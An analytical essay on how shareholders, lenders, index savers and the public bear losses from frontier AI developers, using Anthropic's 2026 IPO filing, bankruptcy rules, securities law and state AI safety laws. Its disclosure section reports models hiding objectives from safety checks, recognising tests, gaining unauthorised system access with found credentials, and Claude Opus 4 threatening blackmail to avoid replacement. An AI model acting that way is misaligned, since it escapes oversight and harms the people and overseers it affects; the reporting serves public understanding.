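# Protecting people who share an AI developer's losses but do not control it

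## Who shares an AI developer's losses without controlling it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time and sells access to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known. Such a company needs more money than any founder has, so it raises funds from shareholders, lenders and suppliers. Its products and data centres also affect many people who have never dealt with it. A small group decides what the company trains and when to release it, and most of the people who would lose from a bad decision have no say in it.

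Company law has long dealt with versions of this problem through disclosure, directors' duties, lawsuits, liability and insurance. These tools mostly developed for losses that a company could pay for. A frontier developer might cause a loss many times larger than everything it owns, and tools that work well for ordinary losses may do nothing about one that large.

A non-controlling stakeholder is anyone who can lose from a company's activity but cannot direct it. Some of these people have bought shares, lent money or signed a contract. An outsider has done none of these things, such as a member of the public whose bank account disappears in a cyberattack. A controller is a person or body with enough votes or appointment rights to decide what the company does.

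### Shares, votes and limited liability

A company is a legal person that owns its own cash and computers, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. People who invest in it in exchange for ownership receive shares. An ordinary share entitles its holder to part of any dividends, and part of whatever would remain if the company sold everything and paid its debts. It also carries a vote, mainly on who sits on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions.

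A company can separate voting control from a financial stake. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, the founders receive one special share with 50.1% of the general votes and no claim on money, while a trust elects most of the board. Ordinary buyers get one vote per share, but together they have only the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders also own ordinary shares. The holdings that Financial Express lists total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, or slightly more excluding unexercised options. The founders therefore hold a majority of the general votes with about a tenth of the financial stake. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders,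 according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the company does. If someone buys $10,000 of shares and the company then causes $50 billion of damage that it cannot pay for, the shares fall to zero, but nobody can take the shareholder's house to cover the damage.

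There are decent reasons for limited liability. Without it, strangers could hardly pool their money, since each would have to watch both the managers and the other shareholders' wealth (creditors would go after the richest first). It also lets a share trade at a single price, because the share's risks do not depend on who holds it. The rule protects people only as shareholders. An engineer or director who personally commits a wrong may still be sued, and courts occasionally set the rule aside where owners have used a company as a sham.

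Under limited liability, any loss the company cannot pay for stays with whoever suffered it. A bank knows this before it lends and can charge for the risk or ask for collateral, but a patient in a hospital that loses power had no chance to negotiate terms.

### The exposed groups

People who can lose from a developer's decisions differ in whether they share in the gains, whether they can demand compensation for bearing the risk, whether they can leave, and whether anything limits their losses.

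| Group | Shares the gains? | Can price the risk? | Can leave? | Cap on the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shareholders | Yes, in proportion to their shares | Partly, by paying less for the shares | Yes, at the market's price | The money invested |
| Index-fund savers | Yes, as a small part of a fund | Hardly: the fund buys what is in the index | Only by selling the fund | The money invested, though other holdings may fall too |
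| Lenders | Interest, and more if their loans convert into shares | Yes | When the loan falls due, or by selling it | The amount lent |
| Employees | Pay, often with shares or options | Partly, when they negotiate pay | Yes, but perhaps not with their shares | The job and the shares |
| Customers | Use of the product | Large ones, by contract | Yes, at the cost of switching | None on knock-on damage |
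| Host communities | Some jobs and tax revenue | Only if they bargain before construction | Hardly | None |
| The public | Only as users, or through wider growth | No | No | None |

The caps limit only what each group can lose in that role. An employee is also a member of the public, and nothing limits what she can lose as one.

Small shareholders seem well placed, mainly because they can sell, but how much that helps depends on how fast the price falls. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so a person who bought at the opening had lost 13% by the close. The price later fell below the $83 that buyers in the offering had paid, then recovered, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Shareholders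 can sell during a slow decline, but after a sudden disaster the price drops before most people have read the news. A disaster at another developer could also hurt them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident with any developer's model could bring a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry.

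Index-fund savers may not know that they own shares in an AI developer. Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December 2026, and more than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track that index, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). A fund that copies an index has to buy shares in the companies it includes, whatever the fund's manager thinks of their safety records.

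Lenders can do far more to protect themselves. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. If $60 billion were outstanding and the used chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion, and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion instead of $30 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes in the same article that such guarantees may lower the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system, so some of it may return to the savers and taxpayers further down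 the table.

The big suppliers are in about the same position as the lenders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors of Anthropic, according to the company's draft prospectus, as described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. They do not control Anthropic, but they wrote their protection into long contracts.

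Employees often depend on the same company for both their salary and their savings. Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding before the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, though The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

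A purely financial failure can hurt a host community, meaning the town or county around a data centre. Anthropic warns that some of its computing providers rely on outside funding to build, and that if this funding dries up, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Anthropic would then be short of computing power, and a county that had already widened the road and granted tax relief would be left with a half-built data centre.

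### The release gamble

An invented example shows why these groups need different kinds of protection. A developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a new model. The release has a 99% chance of going well and adding $20 billion to the company's value, and a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of harm to outsiders, in which case the victims receive everything the company is worth.

For the shareholders, the expected result (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) is a gain:

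0.99 × $20 billion − 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $19.8 billion − $10 billion = **+$9.8 billion**

For everyone together, shareholders included, it is a loss:

0.99 × $20 billion − 0.01 × $3,000 billion = $19.8 billion − $30 billion = **−$10.2 billion**

The $20 billion difference between the two answers is the outsiders' expected uncompensated loss. In the bad case, which has a 1% chance of happening, they suffer $3 trillion of harm and recover $1 trillion, which leaves them $2 trillion short.

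Because limited liability caps the shareholders' loss at $1 trillion, they still expect to gain $9.8 billion if the harm rises from $3 trillion to $30 trillion. Shareholders expect to gain as long as the chance of disaster is below about 1.96%, but everyone together expects to gain only if it is below about 0.66%, or below 0.2% if the harm would be $10 trillion. Between those thresholds, well-informed shareholders who care only about their money would vote for a release that makes the world poorer on average.

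The example leaves out benefits to users, and the total would turn positive if the release were worth a little over $10 billion to them in the good case. But it also assumes that victims could collect the company's full market value. That value reflects the future profits investors expect, and a catastrophe would wipe out much of it. If only $250 billion reached the victims and the other $750 billion vanished, everyone together would expect to lose $17.7 billion, while the shareholders' figure would stay the same.

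It also treats shareholders as people who own nothing else, which fits an index-fund saver badly. If half of the $3 trillion of harm falls on other listed companies, they suffer $1.5 trillion and recover $500 billion from the developer. A 1% chance of that $1 trillion net loss is an expected loss of $10 billion. This exceeds the developer's expected gain of $9.8 billion, so an investor with a slice of the whole stock market expects to lose slightly. Such a saver is closer to an outsider than their stake in the developer would suggest.

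So far a founder with billions and a pensioner with ten shares want the same thing, since each gains and loses in proportion to their holding. Their interests can differ when the controller also gains from something other than the shares. If the chance of disaster rises to 3%, shareholders together expect to lose $10.6 billion and would prefer to wait. A controller who owns a tenth of the shares bears only about $1.1 billion of that loss, and might go ahead if being first is worth more than that to him, whether for the prestige or because he thinks a rival would do worse. The other shareholders need protection from the controller because they bear nine tenths of the loss from a decision they would have voted down.

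Outsiders need protection from shareholders as well as controllers. This complicates the design of protections, because what helps small shareholders can hurt outsiders. In the earlier example of the 1% gamble, a cautious controller who refuses to release costs the shareholders an expected $9.8 billion and spares outsiders an expected $20 billion. If small shareholders had a right to insist on the course most valuable to them, they could force the release when the public would want the controller to refuse.

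### What Anthropic has and what it has promised

Before choosing any safeguard, one needs to know what the company owns, what it owes, and who would bear each further dollar of harm. Anthropic is a convenient first example because it had to publish these figures as part of its listing.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Share sales in November raised a final total of $119.5 billion before fees, with $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier reports of $107.3 billion left out the extra shares that the underwriters later bought. About $2 billion of the total went to the founders for their own shares. The remaining $117.6 billion or so, added to the September cash, gives the company just under $250 billion, less fees and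 whatever it has spent since.

National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, including $313.8 billion of purchase commitments. A further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments is left out of that total because the contracts fix no amount. *Anthropic-IPO* (Walter, Kurschat and Stephan, 2026) reports that a later version of the prospectus raised the $895.4 billion total to about $901 billion, with some $71 billion due within twelve months of 30 September and about $452 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the total is for computing power and the buildings and machines that supply it.

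These commitments differ from a bank loan because Anthropic gets computing power in return, which it sells on in the form of Claude. But it cannot easily cancel them. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, a September draft put the commitments at $518 billion, and Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that amount or would have to pay it regardless of use. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in the draft. Anthropic also has no steady profit to draw on yet. The Business Times reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

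### Where injured people stand among the creditors

If a company cannot pay everyone, bankruptcy law sets the order. In the United States it runs roughly as follows.

1. Lenders with collateral have first claim on that collateral, and owners of leased equipment can generally take it back.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy itself come next, then a few favoured claims, among them recent wages up to a limit and many taxes.
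3. General unsecured creditors share what remains, in proportion to what the company owes them.
4. Shareholders receive anything left over, which is usually nothing. A shareholder who claims damages for having bought on false information generally ranks down here as well.

Injured people belong to the third group unless a special law or fund removes them from it. Their injuries give them no priority, so a person blinded by the company's product recovers the same share of what they are owed as a supplier with an unpaid invoice. Unlike the injured person, the supplier chose to give credit and could have asked for security.

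If Anthropic went bankrupt, its $900 billion of commitments could leave less money for people injured in an AI disaster. When a bankrupt company breaks a long contract, the other side can claim its losses, usually minus what it saves or earns by selling the capacity to somebody else. In ordinary times, these deductions might shrink the claims a great deal. But a disaster that frightened customers away from AI in general would also ruin the resale market for AI chips, so suppliers' claims would be largest just when injured people most needed the money.

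### Losses of $1 billion, $100 billion and $10 trillion

A $1 billion loss is ordinary for a company of this size. Anthropic has already faced a similar one. In 2025 a California judge gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that part of the money was to come from Anthropic's own funds because insurers would not fully cover AI risks. The settlement equalled nearly 5% of all the money the company had raised by then. A $1 billion loss is 0.4% of $250 billion. People who can prove their claims get paid, and shareholders bear the cost. With the company worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, a $10,000 holding would lose about $9, and lenders and suppliers would barely be affected.

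Who bears a $100 billion loss depends on when it must be paid and whether investors stay confident. Anthropic has enough cash to cover it today, with nearly $80 billion left after also paying the $71 billion due within the year. If investors stay confident and put in new money, the shareholders again bear the whole loss, now about 9% of their holdings, and the injured receive everything a court awards them. But large injury cases take years. Someone hurt in 2027 might win in 2031, and by then Anthropic will have had to find $452 billion for its commitments, so its cash today is a poor guide to whether that person would be paid.

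Suppose instead that investors lose faith and the company fails, leaving $150 billion for its general unsecured creditors. Injured people have claims of $100 billion, and suppliers and noteholders have claims of $300 billion, which is a guess at what would remain of the commitments after resale. Each of these creditors recovers 37.5 cents on the dollar. The injured get $37.5 billion and absorb the other $62.5 billion themselves, although the company could have paid them in full if they had been its only creditors. Shareholders lose everything, employees lose both their jobs and their options, and some host communities are left with buildings that nobody wants to rent.

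A loss of $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year, would be catastrophic, meaning larger than the company's assets and insurance combined. Nobody can say how likely such a loss is, but Anthropic acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Insurance would cover little of it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company as saying that no single insurer, and potentially not the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover such an event.

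Shareholders, including the founders, would lose no more than they would in any other failure of the company. Each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. They would lose the stock they kept, but limited liability would, as a rule, protect the money from the sale. Outsiders, their insurers and any governments that stepped in with taxpayers' money would bear nearly all the rest. Even if the company still had its full $250 billion, the injured would recover only about 2.4 cents on the dollar alongside $300 billion of other claims. Paying the injured before the other claimants would have covered them in full after the $100 billion loss, but here it would raise their recovery only to 2.5 cents.

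## What investors must be told, and whether it protects them

Disclosure is the oldest protection for small shareholders. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Congress chose to require disclosure rather than let officials decide which shares were sound enough to sell, as some states did at the time. A company may therefore sell extremely risky shares as long as it is honest about the risk.

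### From the draft to the first trade

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. SEC staff read such drafts and send back questions, and the company revises. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October and added newer figures and a price in later versions. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

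The staff check whether the company has covered the required subjects clearly and consistently, but they do not test its models or audit its safety work. Anthropic states on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what company filings must contain, governs the section on risk factors. The company must discuss, in plain English, the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky, and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. Risks that any company could face belong at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Item 105 does not require the company to estimate each risk's probability or its cost in dollars, or to describe what it is doing about the risk. SEC staff have often asked companies to delete such descriptions because they soften the warning.

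After listing, the company updates its risk factors in annual and quarterly reports. US law has no general rule requiring a company to announce important bad news as soon as it learns of it, but the company must report some events within days, such as a material cyberattack on its own systems.

### Suing over a false or missing statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers claim damages for errors and omissions in the registration statement, the full filing that contains the prospectus. A buyer can claim if the filing misstated a material fact, or left out a fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. She does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed what the filing said, which gives them a personal reason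 to check it.

Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious fault, and the share price fell to $60 when the truth came out. Someone who bought in the offering at $83 could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning would have lost $51.50 a share but could still claim only $23, because section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the offer price. If Anthropic proved that $10 of the fall came from a slump in technology shares, each claim would fall to $13.

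People who buy on the open market can sue under Section 11 only if they show that their particular shares came from the registered offering, the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic's employees could sell some of their own stock from the first day, so a later buyer may be unable to tell whether her shares came from the offering. Section 11 claims also expire three years after the offering at the latest, so a concealed flaw that causes a disaster in 2030 would surface too late for a claim.

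Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under a 1934 statute, is broader and covers false statements in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, including statements in annual reports and interviews. But the investor must prove that she relied on the statement, that it caused her loss, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. Silence is usually not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an investor must point to a statement that the missing fact makes misleading.

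Both rules protect only people who traded in the shares. A hospital that loses its records to a rogue model cannot sue under either, however false the prospectus was. Both rules also punish only dishonesty or omission. If Anthropic truthfully warns of a catastrophe that then happens, its shareholders have no claim over the warning, so disclosing the risk candidly also protects the company from such claims.

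### When a risk is large enough to mention

These rules depend on the word "material". A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court told judges in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. Basic, an industrial company, had denied three times that it was discussing a merger when it was, and shareholders who sold before the announcement sued. A merger can be the most important event in a small company's history, so even tentative talks may be material.

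Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would make its shares worthless. The shareholders' expected loss is:

0.0001 × $1,500 billion = **$150 million**, or 0.01% of the company's value

That is $1 on a $10,000 holding. Accountants judging whether an error in a company's accounts matters often start from a threshold of 5%, which is 500 times as much. Courts do not apply *Basic* as a formula, and a judge might well decide that a small chance of total ruin is important to investors. But the shareholders' expected loss stays at $150 million however much the public would lose. Outsiders' expected harm, before any compensation, would be $1 billion if the disaster did them $10 trillion of harm, and $10 billion if it did $100 trillion.

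Harm to outsiders is undercounted even when it is far too small to bankrupt the company. Item 105 concerns risks to an investment, so harm to outsiders counts only when it hurts the company through damages, lost customers or new regulation. If a model did $100 billion of damage to millions of people, and most of them could not prove which model was responsible, the company might pay out $5 billion. The risk to investors would be that $5 billion plus whatever business the company lost.

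The chance of human extinction gives an investor no financial reason to prefer one asset over another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, remarks that Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. So would government bonds and farmland. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor who believed him might save less and spend more, but the estimate would be no financial reason to discount Anthropic more than any other investment.

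### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic nonetheless wrote a great deal about catastrophe. The risk factors in its filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38, according to the business newspaper Mint.

The most informative passages concern misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Anthropic warns that as models gain autonomy, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned Claude could spoil the work meant to detect misalignment or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic adds that its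 models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports. Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* reports that a September draft also warned that a model may realise it is in a test.

Some of this has already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Mills reports that Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

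Anthropic also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. CBS News quotes the company as saying that flaws in one model could pass into the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive faster than the company can evaluate them. Anthropic says its success depends on having the best models, and concedes that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

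Anthropic links its warning of existential risks particularly to misuse and to AI systems "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The article also reports that the prospectus lists an ethical question among Anthropic's commercial risks: people might raise concerns about consent and "digital slavery" if governments came to see Claude as possibly sentient.

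### What critics say the filing plays down

Thezvi objects that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The sentence about autonomy supports his complaint about the passive voice, since Anthropic itself decides how much autonomy Claude gets inside the company. The passages on safety research and the four break-ins are harder to dismiss, because they discuss Anthropic's own models and the limits of its own staff.

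He also criticises the business plan, reading the filing as making recursive self-improvement its core, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, buyers are paying for one of the main dangers listed in the risk factors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made much the same point to CBS News, saying that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety may fall behind.

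The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) compares the warnings in Anthropic's filing with the promises. The capitalised term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times, but Anthropic also writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Companies put such disclaimers next to almost every aspiration in a prospectus, so this one is little evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere. The disclaimer would still make it hard for investors who paid extra for their shares because of the mission to recover anything if the company failed to achieve it.

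There is a case for the filing too. Mint quotes Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, as saying that requiring companies to set out risks clearly lets people decide whether to put their savings into a deal. The filing also helps journalists, insurers and lawmakers, who can read it without buying shares.

### What other large companies disclose

Anthropic's candour is unusual, judging by *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model sorted the passages into 24 kinds of AI risk, and human reviewers checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging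 a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. They compared the results with an earlier survey in which 272 AI-risk experts rated how severe each kind of harm was likely to be by 2030.

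| Risk | Among the experts' five most severe? | Acknowledged by the largest 100 | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 35% | 16.1% |
| False information | Yes | 16% | 8.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | No | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | Yes | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | Yes | 0% | 0% |

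Across all 24 risks, the researchers found no clear link between a risk's severity and how often companies acknowledged it (rank correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment.

The pattern fits the argument about materiality, though the study did not test that argument. A biased hiring tool brings lawsuits against the company that uses it, and a cyberattack harms the company directly, but a dangerous concentration of power may cost the company nothing. The sample is worldwide, however, so it includes many companies that the SEC does not regulate. It also excludes Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not publicly listed at the time. A company may also manage a risk well without writing about it. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least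 some countermeasures, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to match them to a risk.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus those relevant to their industry and role in AI. They point to Britain, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. That is encouraging, but misalignment has no agreed unit of measurement, as carbon emissions do.

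### Can investors price the risk or stay out?

A defender of disclosure can reply that investors who find the risk too great don't have to buy. The rest can insist on a lower price, which makes it more expensive for dangerous companies to raise money.

Disclosure works reasonably well for ordinary losses. When Anthropic reported weaker revenue growth for the third quarter, prediction markets' estimate of its value fell by about 4%, according to thezvi. Investors could compare that growth with earlier quarters and with OpenAI's. They have much less information for judging the risk of a catastrophe, since none of the warnings quoted above includes a probability. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that the range of risks makes Anthropic unusually hard for public investors to judge.

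Perfect information would change the price very little. If Anthropic faced the 1-in-10,000 risk from the example and investors priced it exactly, its $93.5 billion public offering would have raised about $9 million less, which is too little to make any company delay a model. A 1% chance of ruin would have reduced the proceeds by $935 million, enough for the company to notice, but the price would still reflect only the shareholders' part of the harm.

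An investor who decides not to buy shares protects only their own money. Someone else buys the shares, Anthropic trains the same models, and the investor still faces the same danger as a member of the public. Those who do buy have little power to act on the disclosures they have read. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic warns that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

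The reply is even weaker for index funds, which have to buy the companies in their index. Nasdaq chooses companies for the Nasdaq-100 mainly by size and listing, without weighing their risk factors. If Anthropic had a weight of 2%, a figure invented for illustration, funds tracking the index with $800 billion would have to buy $16 billion of its shares. A saver who objects may have few alternatives in her workplace pension.

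A saver in an index fund can benefit from a filing she never reads, because other investors read it and their trades set the price the fund pays. But traders know when the funds must buy, so they can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. The market price of Anthropic also leaves out what a disaster would do to the rest of her savings. Suppose she has $50,000 in the fund, including $1,000 in Anthropic, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would wipe out Anthropic and cut the value of her other holdings by a fifth. Her expected loss is 10 cents on Anthropic and 98 cents on the other companies. Anthropic's risk factors address the 10-cent loss. The other companies could warn her about the 98-cent loss in their own reports, but few of the world's largest companies mention the most severe AI risks.

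### Telling a specific warning from boilerplate

A quick way to test a risk factor is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and check whether the statement is still true. "Advanced AI could pose existential risks" would be just as true in a filing by OpenAI or Google, so a buyer learns nothing specific about Anthropic from it. The account of a Claude model that found a password and opened somebody's personal information is specific to Anthropic, because it would be false in any other company's filing.

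A warning can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as something that could happen. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let part of a lawsuit against Facebook go ahead because the company had said its users' data could be misused when it already had been. Readers can easily miss this difference, as coverage of Anthropic's passage on blackmail shows. Mills reports that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, whereas IBTimes UK takes the warning to be about future systems only. Mills's account fits the record better, because in tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

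Figures on safety work help investors if they cover a long enough period. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic stated in the September draft that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work during one week in July, but did not disclose how much it spent on safety research. Most companies disclose less than this. Still, one week may not be typical, and a company can choose a week when the share was unusually high. Annual figures with a consistent definition of safety work would let investors see whether the share was rising or falling.

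The best way to tell whether a risk warning is boilerplate is to check it again after a year, because a company has to update its risk factors as its business changes. A reader can compare Anthropic's next annual report with the prospectus and look for new incidents, a longer period behind the 6% figure, and any change in what the company says about its ability to measure alignment. If the report repeats a warning about fast-changing models word for word after a year of new releases, the warning was probably boilerplate from the start.

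## What the public and injured parties must be told

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws, separate from the securities rules, that require the largest AI developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to officials. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the person or organisation its model has harmed.

### Who is covered and what they must publish

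California was the first American state to act. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the legislature passed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for safety and accountability.

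The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* (the final text of the RAISE Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to report.

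The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI and Google signed it and Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements.

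| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a yearly independent audit, redacted | Summary of training data; under the code, safety summaries where needed to manage risk |
| Deadline after an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
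| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
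| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Must the developer tell the injured party? | No | No | No | No |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then alert the appropriate authority, such as the police.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, and how they protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. They can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

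The company tells state officials about risks from models it uses only internally, normally in a confidential summary every three months. The public therefore learns least about the newest models, which the company may use for months before releasing them.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of their owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded company has to name only those with 50% or more. Neither law specifies whether the special share held by Anthropic's founders, which carries voting rights but no economic rights, counts as a 50% "interest". The public might therefore not learn who is in control.

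The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The EU's 3% penalty would be roughly $2 billion on a full year of revenue at that rate. Only the attorney general can sue for the main state penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly give injured people no new right to sue.

### Which incidents count

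The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
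- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second item does not cover a gang that directs a model step by step through a bank robbery, because humans are overseeing the model. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a $500 billion drop in a developer's market value after a disaster would add nothing towards the $1 billion.

A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights; death or injury resulting from a loss of control; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

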